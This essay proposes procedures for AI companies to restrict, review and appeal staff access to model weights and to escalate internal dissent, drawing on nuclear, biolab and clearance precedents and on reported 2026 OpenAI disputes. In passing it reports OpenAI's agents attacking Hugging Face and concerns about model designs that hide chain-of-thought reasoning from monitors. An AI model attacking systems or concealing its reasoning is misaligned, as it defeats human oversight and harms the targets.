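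At laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins, an FBI unit assesses everyone who requests access, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to authorise it, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory also has to judge whether each person is suitable, both before they start and afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* tells the laboratory's responsible official to remove a person's access immediately if the official learns that the person is legally barred, for example because of a felony conviction. It also recommends a committee, where possible, to help the official decide.

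| | Clearances (NRC version) | Human Reliability Program | Nuclear power plants | Suitability for dangerous germs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information that meets listed criteria | Listed behaviour, or any sign of unreliability | A report, an arrest or a failed re-check | A legal bar, or a concern under the laboratory's own rules |
| Who may suspend | The agency | The supervisor, at once | The reviewing official | The responsible official |
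| Standard | Common-sense judgement on all the information | Reasonable belief to remove; any doubt counts against the person | Reason to believe that trustworthiness is questionable | Automatic for a legal bar; otherwise the laboratory's own |
| Notice | Formal notice | In writing within five business days | The grounds, if access ends | Set by the laboratory |
| Reply | Hearing before an examiner | Hearing before a judge, with a lawyer | Additional information | Set by the laboratory |
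| Appeal | Review panel, then a senior official | Under secretary | Independent review inside the company | Set by the laboratory |

The rules for both nuclear systems may change. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended the Human Reliability Program after five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on 9 July after objections, but a parallel proposal remained open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed fewer audits of access programmes and an end to repeat credit checks on plant staff. The commission considers a credit check useful before someone first gets access, but has found that repeating it adds little. This is some evidence that an AI company shouldn't give much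 weight to a flag about debt.

### Removal without a finding

Under the Human Reliability Program, a temporary removal is an "interim, precautionary action". It doesn't establish that the person is unfit, and it isn't in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. AI companies should adopt all of these rules. Their engineers receive much of their pay as shares over several years, so an interim restriction should not delay those shares either.

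The nuclear plant rules also protect some people's records. If an employee reports her own arrest and the plant withdraws her access while it investigates, then restores it, another plant can't later require her to disclose the withdrawal. An AI company could similarly omit from its references any restriction that ended without a finding, which matters because the field has so few employers.

However, the Human Reliability Program sets no limit on how long a temporary removal can last, which is a serious gap. Officials can extend a removal until the person completes a required step, such as medical treatment. A two-year removal amounts to a finding against the person, even if the rules call it temporary. The two-week limit suggested earlier, with written reasons for any extension, would prevent this.

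### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Under the Human Reliability Program, officials deciding whether to certify a person must resolve "any doubt" against that person, and so must a judge who hears the case. The rule is easy to defend for somebody who works on a nuclear bomb. It also suits the first hours after a concern is raised at an AI company, when restricting someone's access does little harm and a theft could not be undone.

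It works badly for the lasting decision. An innocent engineer can rarely prove that she has never copied a file, so some doubt nearly always remains. If only about 4 per cent of flagged staff are real threats, as in the earlier example, a company that permanently excluded everyone it still had doubts about would exclude roughly 25 innocent people for each real threat.

A better rule would count a doubt only if the decision-makers can write it down as a question that evidence could answer. In the case of Ruth, the fictional engineer whose account sent several large files to an unknown outside address, they could ask what was in the files, but they couldn't withhold her access because "something about her is not right." If investigators found that the files were harmless test data, the question would be settled and she would get her access back.

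Sometimes nobody can answer the question, perhaps because the system has deleted its logs. The company may then reasonably keep Ruth away from the weights, since a mistake could do so much harm. But it should not dismiss her over an unanswered question alone, and because the missing logs are its fault, it should keep her on full pay, find her work at the same level and record that it made no finding against her.

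### Employer, investigator and judge

The main US precedent on outside review of clearance decisions gives the government wide discretion. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, and then removed him from his job. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the substance of the refusal. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether the Navy could have moved him to other work. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future conduct, and that an outside body without the relevant expertise is poorly equipped to review it.

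An AI company can't rely on *Egan* when it decides who may use its own weights, because the case concerned the government's control of national security information. A court can still review whether the company broke a contract or discriminated against somebody. But in most of the United States, an employer can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so the law often won't require a hearing. If a company wants its staff to trust the procedure, it should put it in their contracts so that they can enforce it.

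The company also has conflicting interests. Its investigators would like to have been right, its managers want the project finished, and its lawyers may want to avoid admitting a mistake. An AI company has to separate the decision from these interests itself. In the government systems, some of that separation comes from outside, since an FBI unit or a judge from another office takes part. Nuclear plants largely judge their own staff, but under a regulator's supervision.

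### A panel of three

The case of Brian Kelley, the CIA officer whom the FBI mistook for a spy, shows why investigators shouldn't decide about access. By his lawyer's account, the team that suspected him took even his passing a polygraph test as a sign of guilt. Investigators should present what they found, including anything in the person's favour, answer questions, and then leave the room before the decision is made.

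Three people are enough to decide. One should know security but have had no part in the inquiry. Another should be an engineer from a different team who can judge whether an odd transfer might be ordinary work. The third should come from outside both fields, such as a personnel specialist or an arbitrator the company hires for the purpose.

A rough calculation supports a small panel whose members have different backgrounds. If each member judges a case correctly 80 per cent of the time and errs independently of the others, a majority of three will be right about 90 per cent of the time. A panel of five raises this only to 94 per cent, and two more people learn about the accusation. The calculation fails if the members tend to make the same mistakes, as three security officers trained in the same way might.

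The engineer's manager should not be on the panel. In its *FAQ*, the Federal Select Agent Program similarly prefers that the official who certifies a person for work with dangerous germs come from outside that person's supervisory chain. A manager may want to keep a valuable worker or get rid of a difficult one, and could use a security concern to punish a critic. Managers often know the most about an engineer's work, so the panel should hear from them as witnesses.

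Rivals need to stay off the panel too, and they are harder to identify. Ruth's rival may be the colleague who would take over her project, or the head of a team that competes with hers for computing time. The company should tell her who is on the panel and let her object to any member if she gives a reason. Whoever ordered the interim restriction should not serve either, because restoring her access may feel like admitting an error. To make this practical, a company could train about a dozen possible members in advance and draw three by lot.

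The panel should give written reasons for any decision, listing the concern, the evidence on each side, its findings and the access the person keeps. The Human Reliability Program requires officials to explain a reinstatement in writing as well. This is wise because an official who fears blame for a future theft will find it safer to keep someone out, and a good record of the reasons makes it easier to let that person back in.

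### Restrict first, then hear the person

An AI company can suspend a person's access immediately and hold the panel's hearing afterward. Some security staff will object to a panel because a thief can copy the weights in half an hour, and no panel can meet that fast. But the suspension doesn't have to wait for the panel. In the Human Reliability Program, the supervisor acts immediately and the paperwork follows, and at nuclear plants the person has no unescorted access during the review. The hearing doesn't weaken security, because Ruth can no longer reach the weights by the time it takes place.

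Once Ruth has lost her access, the greater danger is delay. Waiting does the company little harm but hurts Ruth a great deal, so nobody with authority is in a hurry. Careful procedures can be slow. The Human Reliability Program allows a total of about 96 days for requesting a hearing, writing the decision, giving notice of it and filing an appeal, not counting the inquiry, the wait for the hearing or the under secretary's deliberations.

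An AI company with a few cases a year can move much faster. These times are suggestions, and they should be counted from when the person learns of the restriction.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Same day | Somebody calls her, explains the restriction and tells her that her pay continues and nobody has made a finding |
| Day 3 | She gets written notice of the concern, the panel's names and the date of the hearing |
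| Day 7 | She receives the evidence |
| Day 11 | She answers the panel in person, in writing or both |
| Day 14 | The panel decides and gives its reasons |
| Day 24 | Last day to appeal |
| Day 45 | An outside adjudicator decides the appeal |

The notice has to be specific enough to answer. Ruth can do little but protest if it mentions only "concerns about data handling". If it lists the dates, the file sizes and the outside address, she may recognise the address as a supplier's test server and tell investigators which contract to look up. She should be able to ask them to check records that might clear her, and the panel should find out whether they checked.

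She may also refuse to answer. Under the Human Reliability Program, people can lose their certification for refusing to cooperate, which is understandable because officials need information to decide whether someone is reliable. But a lawyer may tell an innocent engineer at a private company to stay silent because prosecutors could use her words. The panel should therefore treat her silence as a missing explanation and decide based on the records. If the records leave an important question open, she may lose access to the weights, but she shouldn't lose her job for staying silent.

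Hearings take up senior people's time, but most flags won't need one because a quick look at the logs will settle them. Suppose that ten cases a year reach a panel and that each takes three people two days. If each person costs $1 million a year, or about $4,000 a working day, the panels cost about $240,000 a year. The earlier example put the cost of dismissing an innocent specialist at $5 million, so the panels would pay for themselves by preventing one such mistake every 20 years.

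### An appeal outside the company

Appeals should go to an outside adjudicator, because an appeal to the panel's own boss would be worth little. The adjudicator could be a retired judge with a technical adviser. The company should choose both before it has a case, since it might otherwise pick people likely to agree with it.

The adjudicator should review the evidence as well as whether the company followed its own procedure. The *Egan* decision suggests a narrower role, limited to procedure, which takes less work and leaves predictions about risk to the people who know the systems. But a company can follow every step and still reach an unreasonable conclusion, and its staff have fewer protections than federal employees. The Court's concern about expertise is also easier to address here, because the company can appoint an adjudicator with the relevant knowledge.

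Companies will hesitate, with some reason, to let an outside adjudicator restore access to their most valuable files, since the adjudicator bears none of the loss from a theft. A workable compromise is to make the adjudicator's decision binding on findings, pay and dismissal, but let the board refuse access to the weights if it gives its reasons in writing. The drawback is that Ruth might be cleared and still be unable to do her old job. If a company refused often, its staff would soon stop believing in the appeal.

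### Evidence the person cannot see

Companies can often disclose more than they first think. They can show Ruth the record of a transfer without telling her what file size triggers an alert. A colleague who reported her may fear retaliation. The nuclear plant rules deal with this by letting the company remove the source's name from the file, which the person can still get on request.

A concern is harder for the person to answer when the evidence is classified. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Its priorities include vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI, and the sharing of classified threat intelligence between governments and AI companies. If such sharing grows, a company may receive a warning about one of its engineers that it isn't allowed to repeat to her.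 J. Robert Oppenheimer's lawyers had a similar problem at his 1954 clearance hearing, where they couldn't see some of the documents used against him.

The company should first ask the agency for a summary of the evidence that it can show Ruth. If the agency refuses, a lawyer with a security clearance could see the evidence and argue her side without telling her what it contains. Britain uses such lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration and terrorism cases. They are a poor substitute for a reply from Ruth herself. She may be the only person who can explain a meeting or a payment, and the advocate can't ask her about it.

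Secret evidence can still justify an interim restriction and help investigators decide which logs to search. If the logs support the warning, the company can show her the logs, which mostly solves the problem of secrecy. If they don't, the panel might keep her away from the weights for a while, but it should not use evidence she has had no chance to answer to find that she did something wrong.

### When the flag concerns the boss

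The staff who would normally cut off a flagged person's access may work for the head of security. If he is flagged, they will hesitate to act against him, and he may find out before they act. The company therefore needs to name a substitute for him in advance, such as the general counsel, and give a second administrator or an outside firm the technical means to remove his access. The nuclear plant rules address part of this problem by applying the access programme to the reviewing officials and requiring checks on everybody who handles the personal files.

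A flagged chief executive should be easier to deal with, because a chief executive doesn't need to read model weights. The Human Reliability Program usefully requires officials, before they classify a job as sensitive, to look for other controls that would make the classification unnecessary, and to use them if practicable. If the executive never had access to the weights, there is no access to remove. He could still order somebody else to copy them, so two-party authorisation has to apply to his orders as well.

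If the concern is about the chief executive, board members who don't work for the company should decide the case with an outside investigator, because employees can't be expected to judge their own boss freely. These board members also need to watch for a faction on the board using a security concern to win an argument about strategy. One protection is to limit any interim restriction to sensitive systems and leave the chief executive in the job unless the evidence supports stronger action.

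### When nobody else can do the work

If a colleague raises a security concern about an engineer during a large training run that only she can keep going, her manager will ask for an exception so that she can keep her access. The security officer on duty should decide on the request until the panel has met, and the panel should decide after that. The decision should not be left to the manager, who would bear the effects of a project delay but not most of the damage from a theft.

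Supervised work is the obvious compromise. The engineer explains what to do, and a colleague reads each command and runs it. Suppose a full restriction would delay the training run at a cost of $2 million, and supervision would stop nine out of ten theft attempts. In the earlier example, the expected cost of letting a flagged engineer keep her access fell to $400,000 when that share of attempts was blocked. Even with the colleague's time added, supervision is cheaper than the full restriction. If the full restriction would cost only $200,000, it would be the better choice.

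The Human Reliability Program does not allow this compromise. After an immediate removal, the person may not enter areas where nuclear material is kept, even with an escort. Supervision is easier at a keyboard, because a colleague can take as long as he likes over a command before running it, while an escort beside a bomb may have only a second to react. The nuclear rule is still a useful warning, because supervision protects the weights only if the colleague understands the commands. If she really is the only person who does, he can't tell a repair from a theft, and the company should pause the run.

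## How should disagreement be written down and taken higher?

Anyone who objects to an access decision or to how the company protects its weights should be able to do so in writing and get a written answer from a named person by a fixed date. If that person rejects the objection, it should go to someone more senior.

People need a way to record disagreement and take it higher for different reasons. A panel member may lose the vote on whether Ruth, the fictional engineer, gets her access back. That member has seen all the evidence, and the dispute concerns one person. A security officer may want to restrict a flagged engineer, but management may overrule him because a training run depends on her. This case is the most urgent, since she could copy the weights while people argue. An ordinary employee may object to a practice, such as testing models with too little monitoring. The employee suspects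 nobody in particular and may know only some of the facts, but the weakness could affect every model at the company.

A split vote is also evidence that a decision may be wrong. In the earlier example, each of three panel members judges a case correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. They are right about 98 per cent of the time when all three agree, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time when they split two to one. A company that records only the outcome will treat both kinds of decision alike.

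### The Oppenheimer case

The best-known American dispute over one person's access to secrets involved two split votes. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, was still a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. That November, a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his clearance in December, and he asked for a hearing.

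The Atomic Energy Commission already knew much of the material against Oppenheimer when it cleared him in 1947. He had had communist friends and relatives, and in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach made on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The charges also covered his advice against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which was a disagreement about policy. A company should keep an engineer's opinions about its policies out of her access file.

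A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954. Two members found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted against restoring his clearance. The third, the chemistry professor Ward Evans, dissented because the commission had already cleared Oppenheimer on nearly the same facts. He wrote that refusing him now would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". On 29 June the commissioners upheld the refusal by four votes to one. The dissenter, the physicist Henry Smyth, found no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. He wrote of the security rules that "the system itself is nothing to worship", because it existed to protect secrets and Oppenheimer had protected them.

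Neither dissent changed the result. Evans's dissent went to the commission with the majority's report, but four of the five commissioners still voted against Oppenheimer. Smyth dissented from the final decision, so there was nobody above him to consider his objection. Oppenheimer's consulting contract ran out the day after that decision, and he died in 1967 without regaining his clearance.

The dissents did let later readers see that two people who had studied the same record thought he should keep his access, and why. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision on the grounds that the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not rule on whether he had been a security risk. Her order came 68 years after the vote, too late to help him. To be useful to an engineer like Ruth, a dissent has to go to someone who must answer it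 while the answer can still affect the outcome.

### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its staff two formal ways to disagree. They can refuse to approve a document that a manager has not yet signed (non-concurrence), or challenge an established position with a differing professional opinion. They should normally try an informal discussion before doing either.

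The NRC's non-concurrence directive (2020) applies to people who write, contribute to or review a document. An employee who objects tells their supervisor and the manager due to sign the document, then normally submits a form within five business days. The form gives the reasons for the objection, the likely effect on the agency's work and an alternative. A programme manager checks that the procedure applies and gives the case a number. The employee's supervisor must sign the form to confirm they have read it. A senior manager, usually the one above the person signing the document, is responsible for the reply.

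If the employee has asked for a written evaluation, a coordinator first agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee, which reduces the risk of answering an objection the employee didn't raise. The coordinator then writes an evaluation that an independent reader could follow, and sends the document and the form back to everyone whose approval the document needs. Colleagues who had already approved the document can withdraw their approval. Except in rare cases, the document can't go out until the senior manager has signed the form. The employee still has to carry out work that follows from the decision. The agency keeps the form even if the employee later agrees with the decision.

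A differing professional opinion takes longer, because the agency has already made up its mind. The directive of the NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

1. An employee or contractor submits a form that identifies the existing position, explains the objection, predicts what will happen if the agency ignores it and proposes an alternative. The dissenter also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can suggest experts to review it.
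2. The programme manager aims to decide within ten business days whether to accept the case. If a quick settlement looks possible, the manager brings the dissenter and the decision-maker together, with a goal of another ten business days.
3. A panel of experts who were not involved in the disputed issue reviews it and writes a report.
4. The head of an office or region, or a deputy, makes a decision, gives the reasons and sets dates for any follow-up work.
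5. An employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal.

Staff who fear being identified can ask a manager to submit the opinion for them and relay messages. The procedure doesn't accept fully anonymous opinions, though other offices may look into them.

The goals are 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months altogether, which can be too slow. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one. The NRC approved the owner's requests for 21 days and then 62, and agency staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. A decision that took the current goal of 135 business days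 would come about four months after the 62 days had ended. Under the directive, the programme manager must alert senior officials when an opinion appears to raise an immediate danger, but those officials decide whether to act.

Neither procedure is designed for a case like Ruth's. Non-concurrence excludes documents about individual employees, including decisions about security clearances and access. The differing professional opinion process excludes matters that belong in a grievance or a personnel appeal. These exclusions probably protect privacy and avoid duplicating existing appeals, but those appeals mainly serve the person who lost access. They don't help a security officer who thinks the agency has restored somebody's access by mistake. An AI company can therefore use much of the NRC's method to handle complaints about the company's practices, but it has to write its own rules for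 dissent about an individual employee.

There is little evidence on how well the NRC's procedures work. An NRC poster charts the non-concurrences filed each year from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that ends at 25, a small number for an agency with several thousand staff. Filings could be rare because informal discussion settles most disputes or because people are afraid to file. The chart doesn't show how many filings changed a decision.

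Reviewers have been asking the NRC to handle dissents better for more than a decade. Its Office of the Inspector General audited the non-concurrence process and asked the agency to issue a revised directive by the end of 2011 that set expectations for timing, defined roles and kept dissenters informed. The 2020 directive covers roles and updates to dissenters but still has no fixed time limit. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (October 2025) again recommended faster handling of differing professional opinions, and more ways to settle them without escalation.

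Both directives forbid reprisals, and the 2023 version adds that dissent must not be held against anyone in a performance appraisal. The agency revised both partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals and their chilling effect, so it evidently didn't regard the problem as solved. The ban is hard to enforce because a manager can usually find another explanation for a poor appraisal a year later. The agency also collects figures on reprisal complaints, which should help it notice if complaints increase. An AI company could go further and have someone outside the dissenter's department compare each dissenter's pay, rating and assignments before and after the dissent.

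### What a written dissent needs

Smyth and Evans explained their reasons well, but nobody was obliged to reply to their dissents. The NRC requires a reply, but the disputed action may be over before the reply arrives. A company's dissent form should avoid both problems. In the example below, Ruth's panel voted two to one on 14 March to restore her access, and the third member objects.

| What to record | Ruth's case |
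|---|---|
| The decision in dispute | Restoring her direct access to the weights |
| The evidence | Five files went to the outside address. Investigators recovered three, all harmless test data, and can't find the other two |
| The predicted harm | If the missing files were part of the weights, she could copy the rest |
| The remedy | Ask the supplier that owns the address to search its server for the two files |
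| Who must reply | The chair of the board's security committee |
| The deadline | 17 March |
| Access until then | Still restricted, but only until the reply or the deadline |

The dissenter should sign and date the form, and nobody should be able to edit it afterwards. The remedy should be a specific action, such as searching a server, because someone can do that in an afternoon and settle the question, while "She shouldn't be trusted" invites an argument about Ruth's character. The evidence should include anything that counts against the dissenter's view, such as the three harmless files.

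A rough calculation suggests that a dissent should be able to delay the restoration of access for up to three working days, rather than weeks. In the earlier example, two independent inquiries found nothing, and the chance that Ruth was a threat fell to 0.16 per cent. If restoring a real threat's access carries an expected loss of $100 million, restoring Ruth's carries one of $160,000. An interim restriction that costs $0.2 million over two weeks costs about $20,000 per working day, so three more days cost $60,000. That is worthwhile if the extra review would stop a real threat at least 38 per cent of the time. Eight more days would cost $160,000, which is as much as a perfect review could save.

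It should also allow only one such delay per case. Otherwise a colleague who wants Ruth's project could file a new objection every three days. The NRC won't consider another differing opinion from the same person on a question it has already answered unless there is significant new information, and the same exception would work for an AI company.

If the panel votes to keep Ruth out and one member thinks she is innocent, her access stays restricted while she appeals. She should receive the dissent along with the panel's reasons, because the dissent may contain her best arguments. The outside adjudicator should read it too. If someone objects to a company practice, the practice can usually continue until somebody replies, but the company should pause it if the predicted harm is irreversible and could happen before then.

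Some security officers may file a dissent every time someone regains access, so that nobody can blame them later. Requiring each dissent to include evidence and a specific remedy makes this harder. But the company should be careful about judging dissenters by what happens afterwards. If an officer correctly estimates that an engineer has a 4 per cent chance of being a threat, the engineer will still turn out to be harmless in 24 cases out of 25.

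Company lawyers may dislike putting disagreement in writing, because a written warning that management ignored could be damaging in court. But a record that somebody considered the warning and gave a sensible answer would help the company's defence. Without one, the company would have to rely on people's memories, while the dissenter may well have kept a copy of an email containing the warning.

### An escalation ladder

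An escalation ladder sets out who must answer a dissent and when the dissent moves to the next person. The suggested ladder below has a fast timetable for disputes in which somebody might be able to copy weights, and a slower one for all other disputes.

| Who must reply | What sends the dissent there | Urgent cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security lead | A written dissent from any employee or security officer | 4 hours | 5 working days |
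| Chief executive | The security lead refuses the remedy, misses the deadline or made the disputed decision | 20 hours | 10 working days |
| Board committee | The chief executive refuses, misses the deadline or made the disputed decision | 48 hours | 20 working days |

The urgent timetable adds up to three days, the same as the limit on delaying a restoration. The ordinary one adds up to 35 working days, about a sixth of the time the NRC allows for a decision and an appeal. If a manager misses a deadline, the dissent should move up to the next level automatically. Otherwise, a manager can block it by doing nothing, and the dissenter has to choose between giving up and pestering a superior.

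When management overrules a security officer, any restriction he has already imposed should stay in place until he gets a reply or the three days run out. If a training run depends on the flagged engineer, she can keep working under the supervision described earlier. Whoever made the disputed decision should not answer the dissent. If the chief executive personally ordered the exception, the security officer should go directly to the board committee. The committee's chair needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

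A panel member's dissent also skips the two lower levels, because the panel would lose its independence if the chief executive could overrule it. A dissent against restoring access should go to the board committee, which gets the full three days to answer, because only the board can overrule the outside adjudicator on access.

The committee should also receive a quarterly list of all dissents, including those closed at a lower level and those that missed a deadline. If ten employees have separately complained about the same testing tool, each complaint may look minor to the manager who closed it. A related NRC rule requires any non-concurrence form to go to the commissioners with the document it concerns, so they can't approve a recommendation without having the objection in front of them.

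The cost would be modest. If a company received 25 dissents a year, the top of the scale on the NRC's chart, and each took five days of senior people's time at $4,000 a day, the ladder would cost $500,000 a year. If a theft would cost $1 billion, the ladder would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of one by 0.05 percentage points.

An employee doesn't have to finish the internal escalation process before going to an outside authority where the law protects such a report. NRC staff can similarly take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress, whether or not they use the agency's dissent procedures. An unresolved dissent also doesn't suspend any duty the company has to report an incident.

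### Jack Teixeira's supervisors

An escalation process works only if somebody uses it to report the concern. Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of classified material to an online chat group before his arrest in April 2023. In September 2022, colleagues had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence, and a superior told him to stop. In late October, his superiors told him to stop searching for intelligence he didn't need for his job. In January 2023, somebody again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. Members of the unit wrote memos about these incidents, but he kept his access.

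The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, found that some people in the unit knew of as many as four incidents. Three people who understood their duty to report withheld the full details from security officials because they feared the officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that if any of the three had come forward, the leaks might have ended several months sooner. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

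The supervisors did write things down, so a better form would not have been enough. They decided themselves to deal with the matter locally, and nobody in a position to disagree heard about it. The suggested escalation steps would also have failed here, because each one depends on somebody filing a dissent.

A company can fix this by making escalation automatic. When someone with access to the weights gets a second written warning about handling sensitive data, the warning should go to the security lead within a day, whatever the supervisor thinks of it. In Teixeira's case, the October warning would have reached security officials more than five months before his arrest. He had already been sharing material for months by then, so this would not have prevented the leaks, but it could have ended them sooner.

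Companies also need to address supervisors' fear that a report will lead to an overreaction, or supervisors will avoid writing the second warning. They are more likely to report an engineer they like if they know the first response will be a check of the logs and perhaps two weeks of restricted access on full pay.

### Warnings at OpenAI

Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of the staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the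 hacker had reached only chat channels that were open to the whole company.

In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives a more specific warning. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed.

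OpenAI denies neglecting security. Spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told The New York Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, though he acknowledged "a need to move faster". One of Reuters' sources said that in August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The company also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

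These accounts come largely from unnamed employees, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. They also give an incomplete picture of the company's judgement, because reporters are more likely to hear about a warning that came true than about one that didn't. If executives received 50 warnings that year and sensibly rejected 45, the public would probably hear only about the other five.

Even so, the email exchange is a good test of the ladder. The executives replied to the employees about the release date but not about the risk. Under the suggested rules, that answer would have counted as a refusal, so the objection would have gone to the chief executive and then to the board committee. All three replies would have been due within seven weeks, probably before the attack. At each level, somebody would have had to write down why the release date justified testing with the existing monitoring.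 The ladder would also have involved the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that the president, Greg Brockman, and the security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved.

An escalation ladder might not have changed the outcome. Some board members had Aschenbrenner's memo in 2023, and staff were still complaining in 2026. A ladder can require an answer without ensuring that it's a good one, and a board that wants the model out on time may knowingly accept the risk. A written answer would at least show who accepted it. An executive who has to sign that answer may also think harder about whether more monitoring would delay the release.

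### The board committees in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord under which each company is to have an independent board committee. According to ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the committee will oversee the teams that run the company's controls, receive reports from them and from the company's auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. The committee might therefore seem a natural top level for escalating disagreements.

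Going by the published wording, personnel security is mostly outside the committee's task. The controls monitor models' capabilities and behavior, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". If an engineer directed an AI agent to copy the weights, the committee might hear about it, because a model would have entered a system it shouldn't have. But if she copied them herself, the accord wouldn't require anyone to tell the committee. The accord also lists only teams and auditors as sources of reports, so it gives a security officer overruled by management no right to approach the committee.

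The published text allows a board to give its committee a wider task but does not require it to. The accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies.

The committees are only now being set up. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would aim to have them meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Before then, each board could add two sentences to its committee's terms of reference. The first would make the committee responsible for the security of staff who can reach model weights. The second would let employees write directly to the chair if their dissent has already gone through the chief executive or is about him. At OpenAI, the second sentence should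 also cover the president, Brockman, because he signed the accord for the company and reportedly makes many of the security decisions that employees might dispute.

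## How can a company tell a leak from a safety warning?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sends a document about a new model to a researcher at an outside safety organisation. If the document contains secrets and nobody approved sharing it, she has committed a breach. If the company has asked that organisation to inspect its models, she may only have been doing her job. If she had sent it to a state attorney general instead, it might have been a protected disclosure, which is a report of danger or wrongdoing that an employer isn't allowed to punish. An investigator who knows only that a file left the company can't tell which of these happened.

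An engineer's opinions of the company are a poor guide to whether she leaked information or raised a safety warning. Someone who often criticises the company may also be careless with its secrets or be selling them. The company therefore has to find out whether she broke a rule and, separately, whether it would treat her the same way if she had never complained. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 shows how difficult this is to judge from outside.

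### Three dismissals at OpenAI

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and that Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI allowed to examine the attack.

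All three feared that new model designs would hide the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. Staff can read this reasoning to see what a model is planning, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the attack. Their warning was thus about model design, which was also the subject of the suspected leak.

Most of the dates below come from a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

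| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel |
| August | Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets |
| August | METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records of the attack. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, a private messaging app |
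| 1 September | The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking |
| Later in September | OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Investigators questioned the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI fired the three, by the date that Free Press Journal gives |
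| 8 October | The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees |
| 9 October | OpenAI published a reply |

OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that the researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. The company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In its reply of 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter describes, and denies that it has ever fired anyone for raising concerns.

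The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they deny being the source for The Information's article and say they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They say they never received a written explanation for their dismissals. Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

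Wang says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

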